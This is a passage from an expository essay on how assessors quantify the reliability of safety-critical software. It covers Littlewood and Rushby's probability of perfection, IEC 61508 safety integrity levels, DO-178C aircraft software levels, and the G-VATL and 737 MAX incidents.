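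They mention an alternative by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, which they summarize as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. This holds whatever the dependence between the two beliefs. But it leaves a 15% doubt and puts no limit on how bad the system might be if the claim is false. If a hundredth of that doubt were the probability that the system always fails, the overall probability of failure would be at least 1.5 × 10⁻³.

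### Rushby's budget for a verified channel

In his 2009 paper, Rushby considered where the probability of imperfection for a formally verified channel might come from. For a system in which channel A had a pfd of 10⁻⁴, he proposed a target of 10⁻⁴ for channel B's probability of imperfection, so that the product would be 10⁻⁸. He divided B's target between three sources of error, giving most of it to mistakes in the formal statements and gaps in the analysis, and about 10⁻⁵ to an unsound proof tool.

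He uses "formal statements" to mean the specification and the assumptions the proof depends on. Engineers can test these by trying to prove consequences that should follow from them, and by checking that statements that should be false have counterexamples. They can also run some specifications as programs and watch what happens. He thinks an assessor could, with enough of this work, justify a probability of about 10⁻⁴ for errors in the formal statements.

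Gaps arise when engineers verify one description of the software and then run another. They may prove a property of an algorithm that uses exact square roots and then run the algorithm on a computer that rounds them. Two analysis tools may also interpret the same specification differently. Rushby would generate tests from the most detailed formal specification and run them on the real equipment. He thinks testing and other scrutiny could bring this source of doubt down to "a similar figure". For the prover, he suggests that a small trusted core or several different checkers could justify a probability of 10⁻⁵ or less.

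| Source of imperfection in B | Share of a 10⁻⁴ target, if the two larger sources share equally | What Rushby thinks an assessor could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formal statements | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Gaps in the analysis | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Unsound prover | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Total | 10⁻⁴ | About 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The figures he considers achievable add up to about twice the target, which would make the system's pfd about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁸. The difference hardly matters, because he gives the figures only to the nearest power of ten. Adding them is also slightly pessimistic, because one program may have several kinds of error at once.

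A more serious problem is that the budget excludes mistakes in the system's basic requirements, which Rushby says are apparently the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. He reasons that a verified backup channel would be small and would take its requirements directly from the safety case. An error in them would cast doubt on the whole system's certification, so he does not count it against formal verification. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility between engineers, but the tank's owner faces the risk from both kinds of error. Three years later, Littlewood and Rushby included the risk of requirements errors in C. With C at 10⁻⁵, the excluded error contributes about 500 times as much as the 2009 budget's total does after it is reduced by PA.

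Rushby was cautious about the numbers. Earlier in the same paper he writes that he cannot suggest how much each hazard contributes, only their relative importance. He gives the figures in his conclusions "to make these proposals concrete", and calls for assessors to try the method on real systems.

### What could support a figure of one in ten thousand

Suppose an assessor wants to show from past experience that no more than 1 formal specification in 10,000 contains a dangerous error. The calculation used for failure-free tests also applies here. If n comparable specifications contain no such error, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. A claim of 10⁻⁴ would therefore require about 30,000 specifications without a dangerous error. A computer can run 30,000 tests, but engineers take weeks or months to write each specification.

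The assessor would also need to know that the 30,000 specifications were free of errors. An error can remain hidden for years if the conditions that reveal it never occur. If reviewers and users would find only half of any errors, the assessor would need 60,000 specifications.

Any choice of comparable specifications is open to dispute. Rushby mentions a study of specifications in Z, a mathematical notation, that had been written without mechanical checking. Some were of industrial significance. When researchers analysed them with software tools, they found flaws in most of them. On that evidence the rate of error is above 50%, some 5,000 times the target. But Rushby's verified channel would have a far simpler specification, which engineers would have checked mechanically and challenged in several ways. Many of the flaws in the Z specifications may also have been harmless. Another possible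 reference class is the bugs that users have found in verified systems such as CompCert, though these come from a handful of systems and are mostly in parts the proofs don't cover.

Restricting the class to short safety specifications by one experienced team would make the cases more alike, but a team might write only ten in a decade. If none of the ten had an error, the upper bound on the probability of error would be about 0.3. A class of 30,000 specifications would include many from teams that use other methods and work on other problems.

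Littlewood and Rushby intend the figures they propose for an assessment to represent the assessor's beliefs, not to have "aleatoric, in-the-world meaning". They use the imagined population of programs to explain what pB is, and the assessor estimates it by expert judgement. They acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they "really have little idea" what values assessors would choose in practice. Because of this, they use a cautious 10⁻² for PB in their main example, although they regard values down to 10⁻⁴ as credible.

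An assessor can arrive at a probability of 10⁻⁴ without seeing 30,000 specifications. Suppose the assessor starts with a 10% chance that the formal statements contain a dangerous error, and the engineers then challenge them in three independent ways, each of which would reveal 90% of errors. If none of the challenges reveals anything, the probability of an error falls to about 10⁻⁴. This result depends on the challenges being independent. If 1 error in 100 comes from a misunderstanding that all the engineers share and that no challenge can reveal, the probability falls only to about 1.2 × 10⁻³, and more challenges of the same kind would barely reduce it further. An assessor who gives a figure of 10⁻⁴ is therefore claiming that almost no error would escape every check, and there is seldom direct evidence for that.

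A larger PB is much easier to defend. In Littlewood and Rushby's main example, PB is 10⁻² and the system's pfd is within a factor of two of the limit set by C. Supporting that PB with a failure-free record would still take a lot of comparable specifications, about 300, but a belief of 1 in 100 is also less sensitive to rare misunderstandings that everyone shares. The method therefore works best where it needs only moderate confidence in the proof.

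### Learning from systems that have not failed

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to show how failure-free operation increases an assessor's belief that a single system is perfect. The assessor must first state a prior belief in perfection and how often the system would be likely to fail if it were imperfect. Handling 10,000 demands without a failure is strong evidence of perfection if an imperfect system would fail once in 1,000 demands, but almost none if it would fail once in a million. The researchers do not claim that the numbers in their examples are realistic.

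Their 2018 paper also uses the record of earlier systems that the same developers built with the same methods. It treats the development process as producing programs, some share of which are perfect. Each earlier system that runs without failure is evidence that this share is high. The UK Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Industry Forum commissioned this research to support safety cases for reactors, according to a submission to REF 2021, a British assessment of university research.

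In the simplest version, the assessor begins with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the programs are perfect, and a 10% doubt that at least 99% are. Every earlier system has handled 10,000 demands without failure. The researchers then calculate the largest doubt that is still consistent with these opinions and this record:

| Earlier systems | pfd of an imperfect program | Doubt that at least 90% are perfect | Doubt that at least 99% are perfect |
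|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| 50 | 10⁻³ | 0.0005 | 0.053 |
| 50 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.048 | 0.098 |

A record of 50 good systems reduces the doubt about the weaker claim a hundredfold, but only if imperfect programs fail fairly often. Even then, the claim allows pB to be as high as 0.1, a thousand times Rushby's target. Zhao and colleagues say that an assessor is unlikely to have a record of as many as 50 similar systems.

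They also discuss which systems count as similar. The case for similarity is strongest for a line of products from one company, with the same team, tools and working conditions. A broader class, such as all software of a certain size developed under one standard, would supply more examples. But closer investigation would probably reveal systematic differences between them, and the assessor might unintentionally have heard mainly about the successes. The same product running in many plants could provide a larger sample, but only for claims about that product alone. The proof of the rule pA × pB does not apply here, because pB would describe a randomly chosen plant and pA the particular plant under assessment.

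The results depend heavily on the assessor's initial opinions. In the simple version, an assessor who states only one of the two doubts learns nothing from the earlier systems, however many there are. In a more general version, which does not assume a particular failure rate for imperfect programs, a good record can increase the doubt. With ten failure-free systems and minimal opinions, the doubt rises from 0.05 to about 0.057, because the calculation uses the most pessimistic beliefs that fit what the assessor has said. These include a process in which slightly fewer than 90% of programs are perfect and the rest are reliable enough to pass every test, which would produce an unbroken record of success.

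Much of this difficulty comes from imperfect programs that rarely fail, because no realistic amount of testing can distinguish them from perfect ones. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement of perfection in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, and consider a channel that is "quasi-perfect", meaning close enough to perfect for practical purposes.

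The textbook chapter accepts Littlewood and Rushby's formula but criticises the evidence used in such calculations, doubting most claims that past use has shown software to be reliable. An operating record has to meet the same strict conditions as statistical tests, and few records do. The chapter adds that an assessor cannot relax these conditions slightly and accept slightly lower confidence, because a small change in a program's inputs can change its behaviour completely.

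Zhao and colleagues themselves object to one part of the 2012 method, writing that people find it very difficult, "if not impossible", to state joint beliefs about pA and pB. Their own method requires less, but the numbers people supply can still decide the outcome. They imagine a plant operator and a regulator negotiating over a system with 50 failure-free predecessors. The two discuss, among other numbers, the largest share of programs that could be imperfect and still pass every test. When they nearly agree on this share, at 0.0095 and 0.0098, their final doubts about the 90% claim are 0.0005 and 0.0012. When the operator says 0.0091 and the regulator says 0.098, the doubts are 0.0005 and 0.11. The calculation shows them which opinion to argue about, but the 50 successful systems cannot settle the disagreement, because an imperfect program that passes every test leaves the same record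 as a perfect one.

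## Safety integrity levels in industry and the confidence behind them

Littlewood and Rushby's method requires an assessor to estimate the probability that a program is perfect. Engineers in many industries instead use four grades called safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. The grades come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Omron, a maker of industrial controls, explains that each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities and affects how rigorously engineers must develop the system. For software, it is unclear how the rigor of development relates to the probability of failure.

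### From a tolerable risk to a level

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, such as shutting a gas valve when the pressure in a tank is too high. Engineers estimate how often the dangerous situation would arise and how often they could tolerate an accident. Dividing the tolerable accident rate by the rate of dangerous situations gives the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (pfd). Suppose the tank's pressure passes the limit once in 10 years, and the owner can tolerate one rupture in 5,000 years. The function may then fail on at most 1 demand in 500, a pfd of 2 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band.

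PR electronics, a manufacturer of SIL-certified devices, lists these bands:

| Level | pfd, for functions needed rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The definitions volume of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) gives the lowest permitted target for a single system as 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC considers this the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present, but accepts that simpler designs might do better. The British nuclear regulator is more cautious and sets a limit for computers of 10⁻⁴ per demand, ten times higher than IEC's.

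### Calculated hardware and prescribed software methods

Engineers can calculate how often hardware will fail at random, because manufacturers have failure records for many identical parts. Suppose valves of the tank's type jam open about once in 300 years of service, and staff test the valve once a year. A jam stays hidden for half a year on average, so the valve is out of action about 1/600 of the time. Its pfd is about 1.7 × 10⁻³, which meets the owner's target. With a test every two years, the pfd would double to 3.3 × 10⁻³ and miss the target but stay within the SIL 2 band.

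Mistakes in a specification or a program cause what the standard calls systematic failures, and no comparable records exist for a new program. PR electronics' *SIL Part 3* lists three conditions for a safety function to reach a level. Two concern the hardware's random failures and its architecture. The third is "systematic capability". The standard, as quoted by the training and consultancy firm Silmetric (2014), defines this as a measure of confidence, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4, that a component is sufficiently free of systematic faults for the level in question.

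Software gets its grade from how it is developed. An annex to the standard's software volume lists techniques for each stage of development, and developers who omit a highly recommended one must justify the omission to an assessor. The IEC also classifies software tools by the damage their errors could do. A proof checker would belong to class T2, because a bug in it can hide a defect in the program but not introduce one. An optimising compiler belongs to T3, because it can introduce defects.

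IEC says that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". In the same sentence, it allows developers to claim that a safety function achieves its target failure probability if they have met all the standard's requirements. The level that a function needs is therefore a probability, but IEC treats a software level that describes effort as sufficient to meet it, without giving a calculation that connects the two.

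itemis, a software company, avoids the problem by applying the bands only to random hardware failures. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, reply that a numerical level for a whole function implicitly includes its software. Their reading fits the owner's needs better, since the tank can rupture whether grit or a programming error keeps the valve open. Suppose the software fails on 5 demands in 1,000, which is within the SIL 2 band. Together with the valve's 1.7 in 1,000, the function fails on about 6.7 in 1,000, more than three times the owner's limit. A calculation that covered only the hardware would show that the function had passed.

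### Whether the methods deliver the band

IEC bases its requirements for avoiding systematic faults on industry experience and judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues say that judging a system's level from its compliance with standards has not been validated or calibrated, and that the standard ignores some factors that affect reliability, including software size. Suppose the prescribed methods leave an average of one dangerous fault per 10,000 lines. A 500-line program would then probably have none, but it could have the same level as a 100,000-line program, the size of Sizewell B's, which would have about ten.

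If a safety function is needed once a year, each system-year of service counts as one of the tests described earlier. Checking the bands directly at 95% confidence would then take about 3,000 system-years without a failure for SIL 3 and 30,000 for SIL 4. Combining the records of different products would show only their average reliability, so one poor product could go unnoticed among many good ones.

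Assessors sometimes question the development process. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, doubts about how the Sizewell B software was developed led to a tenfold increase in its judged probability of failure on demand (pfd). This correction was also a judgement, and it does not show the software's actual pfd.

The levels can still be useful for deciding where to spend effort. A company with forty safety functions should probably examine its SIL 3 software more closely than its SIL 1, even if neither performs within its band. The accuracy of the numbers matters more when engineers multiply the pfds of several protective systems to show that a plant meets its target. If two independent systems each have a claimed pfd of 10⁻² but a true pfd of 3 × 10⁻², they will fail together nine times as often as calculated.

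### What doubt does to a claimed level

Suppose an assessor thinks that the valve system's pfd is most likely 0.003, roughly the middle of the SIL 2 band, but is not sure. The assessor's probability that the system fails on the next demand is the average of the possible pfds, weighted by how likely each one seems. The true pfd can be at most 0.003 below this estimate but far more than 0.003 above it, so greater doubt tends to raise the average.

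Bloomfield and colleagues represent the assessor's opinion by a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail towards high values. If the peak stays at 0.003 and the curve becomes wider, their formulas give the following results:

| Confidence that the system is SIL 2 or better | Average pfd | Level of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004 | SIL 2 |
| 67% | 0.01 | Boundary of SIL 2 and SIL 1 |
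| 42% | 0.026 | SIL 1 |

In all three rows, the assessor's most likely value is in SIL 2, but the average moves into SIL 1 when confidence is below about 67%. The 1998 edition of the standard required 70% confidence in hardware failure data, just above this point, and its software volume did not mention confidence.

Experts can seldom describe their opinion as a complete curve. They may only be willing to say that they are 99% sure the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. Let y be the claimed pfd and x the doubt about the claim, which is 0.01 in this example. To find the worst case, Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the pfd is exactly y if the claim is true, and that the system fails on every demand if the claim is false. By the total-probability formula used earlier for the valve:

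P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the expert with 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴, the guaranteed figure is 0.0101, which is just inside SIL 1, although the claimed 10⁻⁴ is at the best end of SIL 3.

If a system needs a pfd of 10⁻³, an expert could support it with any of these statements:

| Claimed pfd (y) | Largest acceptable doubt (x) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
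| 10⁻³ | 0 | 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0009 | 99.91% |
| 0 (the system never fails) | 0.001 | 99.9% |

For a target of 10⁻³, making a stronger claim hardly reduces the confidence needed, because the expert's doubt alone must not exceed 10⁻³. For a target of 10⁻⁵, the expert would need at least 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues think that real experts are unlikely to express such confidence, and that others would not believe them if they did.

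The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the system always fails if the claim about it is false. If the expert were certain that the 10⁻⁴ claim was wrong by at most a factor of 100, the worst possible pfd would be 10⁻², and about 91% confidence would be enough for the 10⁻³ target. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but consider it harder to defend. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance that the system always fails would push the total pfd back above the target.

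Testing is a better way to reduce the pessimism, since it quickly exposes systems that fail often. For the expert with 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴, a hundred failure-free tests would lower the worst-case figure from about 0.01 to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, provided the tests were realistic and their verdicts reliable. The tests only have to make a very high pfd implausible, because the expert's other evidence already supports 10⁻⁴.

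Assessors often allow for doubt by treating a system that looks like SIL 2 as SIL 1. Where a case rests on compliance with prescribed methods, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest deducting at least two levels. Software developed to SIL 4 would then support at most a SIL 2 claim, and software developed to SIL 2 would support no SIL claim. The size of the deduction is a judgement based on a model rather than on a record of how such software has performed. A study involving two of them proposes more generally that engineers should make the risk as low as reasonably practicable and also be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable" in a claim.

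Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, also consider numerical confidence useful for graded schemes such as SILs. Engineers normally collect less evidence for less dangerous functions, and a number can help them justify how much less. Bloomfield and Rushby describe these numbers as subjective judgements, which assessors should preferably reach by consensus.

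### Twelve assessors and one system

Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts from several European countries to judge the pfd of the same system, which came from a public case study by Cemsis, a European nuclear research project. All the experts were familiar with safety systems, and some had many years' experience developing or assessing them.

The experts gave judgements four times: after a 20-minute presentation, after receiving any extra information they had individually requested, after seeing what the others had requested, and after a group discussion. Three of them doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90% confident that the system was SIL 2 or better, yet the group's average pfd was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. These figures probably describe only the other nine experts, since including three strong doubters among the twelve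 would have reduced the overall confidence to well below 90%.

The paper does not state how much the doubters changed the average, but the effect could be large. If nine experts have an average pfd of 0.01 and three say 0.1, the average for all twelve is about 0.033. If the three say 0.5, it is about 0.13, which is too high even for SIL 1. A minority can therefore determine the level if everyone's opinion counts equally. Excluding the minority would require a reason to think they are wrong.

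Nobody could compare the judgements with the system's true probability of failure on demand, so the exercise shows that experts disagree but not which of them were right. Bloomfield and colleagues use the exercise mainly to support their choice of a lopsided curve.

### Software proven in use

Developers may also use a program's service record as evidence, which the standard calls "proven in use". The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that showing a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, the minimum for SIL 1, takes nearly 500,000 failure-free hours at 99% confidence. That is more than 50 years for one machine, though the hours can be split among several copies if they run under the same conditions. By the same calculation, SIL 4 would take about 460 million hours, or more than ten years with 5,000 copies running.

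The required confidence also makes a large difference. The hardware volume of the 1998 edition required 70% confidence in an operating history. At that confidence, about 120,000 hours would be enough for SIL 1.

The hours must also meet the same conditions as statistical tests, so strictly speaking the count restarts after every update. For this reason the chapter calls the standard's guidance "all but inapplicable" to most software. A proven-in-use argument therefore suits a small program that runs unchanged on thousands of machines much better than one updated every few months.

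### The third edition

IEC is preparing a third edition of the standard. Voting on the software volume closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 entry for it. The new volume clarifies the requirements for formal methods throughout software development and adds requirements for software tools. IEC's 2026 entry for the volume on techniques lists new wording, explanations and examples in the annex on software proven in use.

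IEC's 2025 draft of the general requirements also covers some AI software. It distinguishes three classes of software technology. The draft applies to the first class as it stands, and to the second only with additional requirements from another document. For the third class, engineers can apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs the software, but the draft does not cover the software itself.

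The safety integrity level that a function requires is different from the systematic capability that its developers achieve. The IEC states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it permits developers to claim the target probability once they have met every requirement.

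## Passenger aircraft, where software is given no failure rate

Aviation authorities grade software by how carefully its developers work, much as the IEC does with safety integrity levels. But a manufacturer cannot use the grade to claim a failure probability for its software. Aircraft certification has a well-known figure, one failure in a billion flight hours, but engineers calculate it from hardware failures and leave out software errors.

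### Where one in a billion comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every catastrophic failure condition, normally one that would destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can comply, defines "extremely improbable" conditions as those that nobody expects to occur during the operating life of all the aircraft of one type.

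Rushby shows how this definition leads to a number. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. The fleet then flies about 10⁷ hours in total. Suppose also that engineers find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, or 100 in all. If the fleet is to suffer no more than about one of these failures in its lifetime, each can occur at a rate of at most:

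1 / (10⁷ hours × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

At this rate, each failure has about a 1% chance of occurring in the life of the fleet. If all 100 were at the limit, the chance of at least one accident would be 63%. "Extremely improbable" therefore describes each condition separately, not the aircraft as a whole. The result also depends on fleet size. A type with 5,000 aircraft, each flying the same hours, would have about 50 such accidents if every condition were at the limit.

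The FAA traces the number to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so it allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both derivations rely on the assumed figure of 100.

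### An aid to judgement

The FAA published the amended rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Three days later, on 30 August 2024, it issued the current circular, replacing one from 1988. The circular describes its probability ranges as "aids to engineering judgment". A typical calculation combines two failures. If a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed without anyone noticing, and the main device fails once in a million hours, the aircraft loses both about once in a billion hours.

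No single component failure may be catastrophic, however rarely it occurs. A calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is extremely improbable, because data on component failures are imprecise. For the same reason, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit. A figure below 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA says its numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

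It is less clear whether the 10⁻⁹ limit covers failure conditions caused by software errors. The FAA's definitions suggest that it does, since errors as well as failures can cause a failure condition. But an error does not itself count as a failure, and the FAA intends the numbers only for contributors it calls "statistically controllable". For systems too complex to test completely, manufacturers deal with errors through development assurance, which is planned work to show "to an adequate level of confidence" that they have found and corrected the errors. The FAA does not express this confidence as a probability.

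Adding up only the hardware failures gives the same total as assuming the software can never fail. As with the gas valve, even a small chance of a software error could add more to the total than all the hardware failures. If a program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error that would cause a catastrophic condition once in 10,000 hours, it adds 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit. The US National Research Council committee that studied nuclear plants thought leaving software out of a risk analysis was worse than including a doubtful figure. Aviation authorities chose to leave it out, but they also require designs that can survive individual failures.

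### Levels and objectives

The FAA recognises a document called DO-178C as an acceptable guide to developing aircraft software. The worst effect of a software failure determines the software's level, and the level determines which objectives its developers must meet. Typical objectives are that the software requirements agree with those of the wider system, and that tests exercise the code thoroughly. Rushby gives the number of objectives at each level in the previous edition, DO-178B:

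| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major: significantly reduced safety margins | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |

The limits apply to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems. DO-178C warns against treating a software level as a failure rate. It also gives no guidance on reliability models, which predict failures from development and test data, because its committee did not trust their results.

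### 114,000 years of testing

The committee had good reason to doubt that anyone could measure such a rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated that a test running ten copies of a system day and night could take 114,155 years. They assumed a constant failure rate and a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a 10-hour flight. One copy would then fail once in about 10¹⁰ hours on average, so the expected wait for the first failure among ten copies is about 10⁹ hours. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be about 114 years.

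The target in this example is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the FAA's limit. At the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, ten copies would take about 11,400 years to produce a failure, but a test that stops at the first failure gives only a crude estimate. By the same reasoning as for Sizewell B, the ten copies would have to run for about 34,000 years without failing to support 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence.

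Reaching the target by correcting errors as they appear would take too long. Butler and Finelli estimated the time by projecting forward the improvement seen in an experiment on six programs. One program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as its developers removed six bugs. To meet the target while handling ten inputs a second, it would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

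Flight software is hard to test partly because it works so fast. Butler and Finelli accept that if a system handled only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test it in about 16 months. But a flight control program handles at least ten inputs every second. A reactor protection system is easier to test because it rarely has to act, and the target for the software at Sizewell B was only 10⁻³ failures per demand.

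### What one more objective does to a probability

If nobody can measure the failure rate, it is hard to see why level A software is suitable where the limit is 10⁻⁹ and level B only where it is 10⁻⁷. Rushby asks how the eight objectives that level B adds to level C could reduce the probability of failure from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. In DO-178B, level A adds only one more objective, a stricter rule about which tests to run.

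Suppose the program shuts the gas valve if the pressure is high or the sensor has failed. For level B, the tests must make the program both shut the valve and leave it open, so one test at high pressure and one at normal pressure are enough, both with a working sensor. For level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, so engineers must add a test at normal pressure with a failed sensor. This test might well reveal a mistake, but engineers choose it because of how the program is written, not how often sensors fail, so a pass does not measure the program's failure rate.

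Rushby answers with Littlewood's idea of perfection. Extra objectives increase an assessor's confidence that the software is perfect, so level A software is more likely to be perfect than level B.

Rushby's example of a fleet shows how much confidence this would take. Over 10⁷ flight hours, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a 1% chance of at least one failure. An assessor who is 99% confident that the software is perfect can accept the same 1% chance without knowing how often imperfect software fails. At the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷, the chance is 63%, so 37% confidence is enough. At the major limit of 10⁻⁵, the fleet would have about 100 failures, so the assessor needs hardly any confidence in perfection. Rushby does not calculate these figures, but they make his proposal more plausible, since people can at least discuss 99% confidence. However, the chance of imperfection has to fall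 from 63% at level B to 1% at level A, and it is hard to believe that one rule about tests achieves this.

The official documents do not explain what the extra objectives achieve. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, notes that DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software without an explicit rationale for them. He reconstructs part of the reasoning from the section on software requirements, whose main purpose is to ensure that these include everything the system requires, correctly stated, and nothing else. Five further objectives do not bear directly on this purpose. One of them is that the requirements should be verifiable, which does not make them right but makes a mistake in checking them less likely. On this account, extra objectives strengthen an argument, but not by a measurable amount.

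Authorities avoid false precision by assigning no number, but this is a disadvantage when a developer wants to replace some of the required tests with a formal proof. DO-178C permits alternative methods if the developer can explain why they meet its objectives, which Rushby considers difficult when the standard contains no explanation of its own methods. His probability of perfection would give the developer and the authority figures to compare, but both would have to supply them by judgement.

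### An alarm that worked as programmed

The Airbus A340 fuel emergency that Littlewood and Rushby discuss also shows how an error can escape such calculations. The aircraft left Hong Kong at 16:21 UTC on 7 February 2005. Its automatic fuel transfer stopped soon after 19:30, and for the next eight hours the engines drained the inner wing tanks without their being refilled. At about 03:30 one engine ran down. A second began to lose power a few minutes later, but recovered when the pilots opened the valves that connect the tanks. They landed at Amsterdam on three engines. The official British investigation, *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007), found that more than 11 tonnes of fuel had stayed in the centre and trim tanks until the pilots began to transfer it manually.

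The first of the two fuel computers was in control and probably lost its ability to send commands and warnings. The second did not take over, probably because it had already recorded a fault and so had a lower health rating. A checking processor inside the first computer should have detected the missing low-fuel warning and shut that computer down, but software errors prevented this. The warning computer ignored the separate low-fuel alarm, as programmed, because one fuel computer still appeared to be working.

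The last of these is the clearest example of software that met its requirements but did not prevent the emergency. Barnett recommended that Airbus review the logic so that the separate device would always trigger a warning. Both computers passed every bench test, so testing never revealed why the first computer's outputs had failed.

Suppose engineers had calculated the risk beforehand from these hypothetical figures: the computer in control loses its outputs once in 100,000 hours, the second computer fails to take over 1 time in 1,000, and the separate alarm fails 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying these gives 10⁻¹¹ per hour, well below the limit for catastrophic failures. But if the logic always ignores the alarm in this situation, the last factor should be 1. If the health ratings also prevent the second computer from taking over, the result is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a million times higher, and more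 reliable components would not have corrected the mistake.

### Pilots in the calculation

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false reading. This set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it. It had tested the nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. Indonesian investigators of the first crash concluded that Boeing's assumption about pilots was consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

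Classifying a failure as major allows it to occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the catastrophic limit. It also exempts the failure from the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, which a design that relied on one sensor would have broken. If the sensor gave a dangerously false reading once in a million hours, ten times less often than the major limit allows, pilots would have to fail to recover less than 1 time in 1,000 to keep the crash rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Boeing's assumption about pilots therefore implied a failure rate at least this low, but the calculation never included it as a number.

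The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors. If a warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, analysts may assume that the crew responds correctly. In its 2024 circular, the FAA asks manufacturers to confirm this with pilots and specialists in human behaviour, and to consider what happens if the crew reacts late or not at all. The circular also emphasises clear documentation of pilot response times, as Congress required in a 2020 law passed after the crashes. These changes should make a bad assumption easier to find, but the estimated probability of a crash still depends on a yes-or-no judgement about what pilots will do.

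### What the safety record supports

Supporters of the current approach can cite its safety record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that modern aircraft were extraordinarily safe and that nobody had traced a serious incident to faulty software. The FAA has kept the numbers from the Concorde programme because aircraft designed under its combined guidance have been acceptably safe in service.

A billion flight hours without an accident caused by faulty software would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the total rate of such accidents is at most 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The average across 100 failure conditions would then be at most 3 × 10⁻¹¹ each, well within the limit. No test before certification could provide evidence this strong. But the average covers many different programs, and an unusually bad new one could still have a far higher rate.

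The record also depends on what counts as faulty software. Rushby sets aside incidents due to faulty requirements because DO-178C does not cover them. This is fair when judging the standard, but it excludes the 737 MAX crashes, in which the software largely did what its designers intended. G-VATL is harder to classify, because the investigators found errors in the fuel computers' software but did not list them among the main causes. Passengers are at risk from faulty requirements as well as faulty software, so the record that matters to them is worse than the one for software alone.

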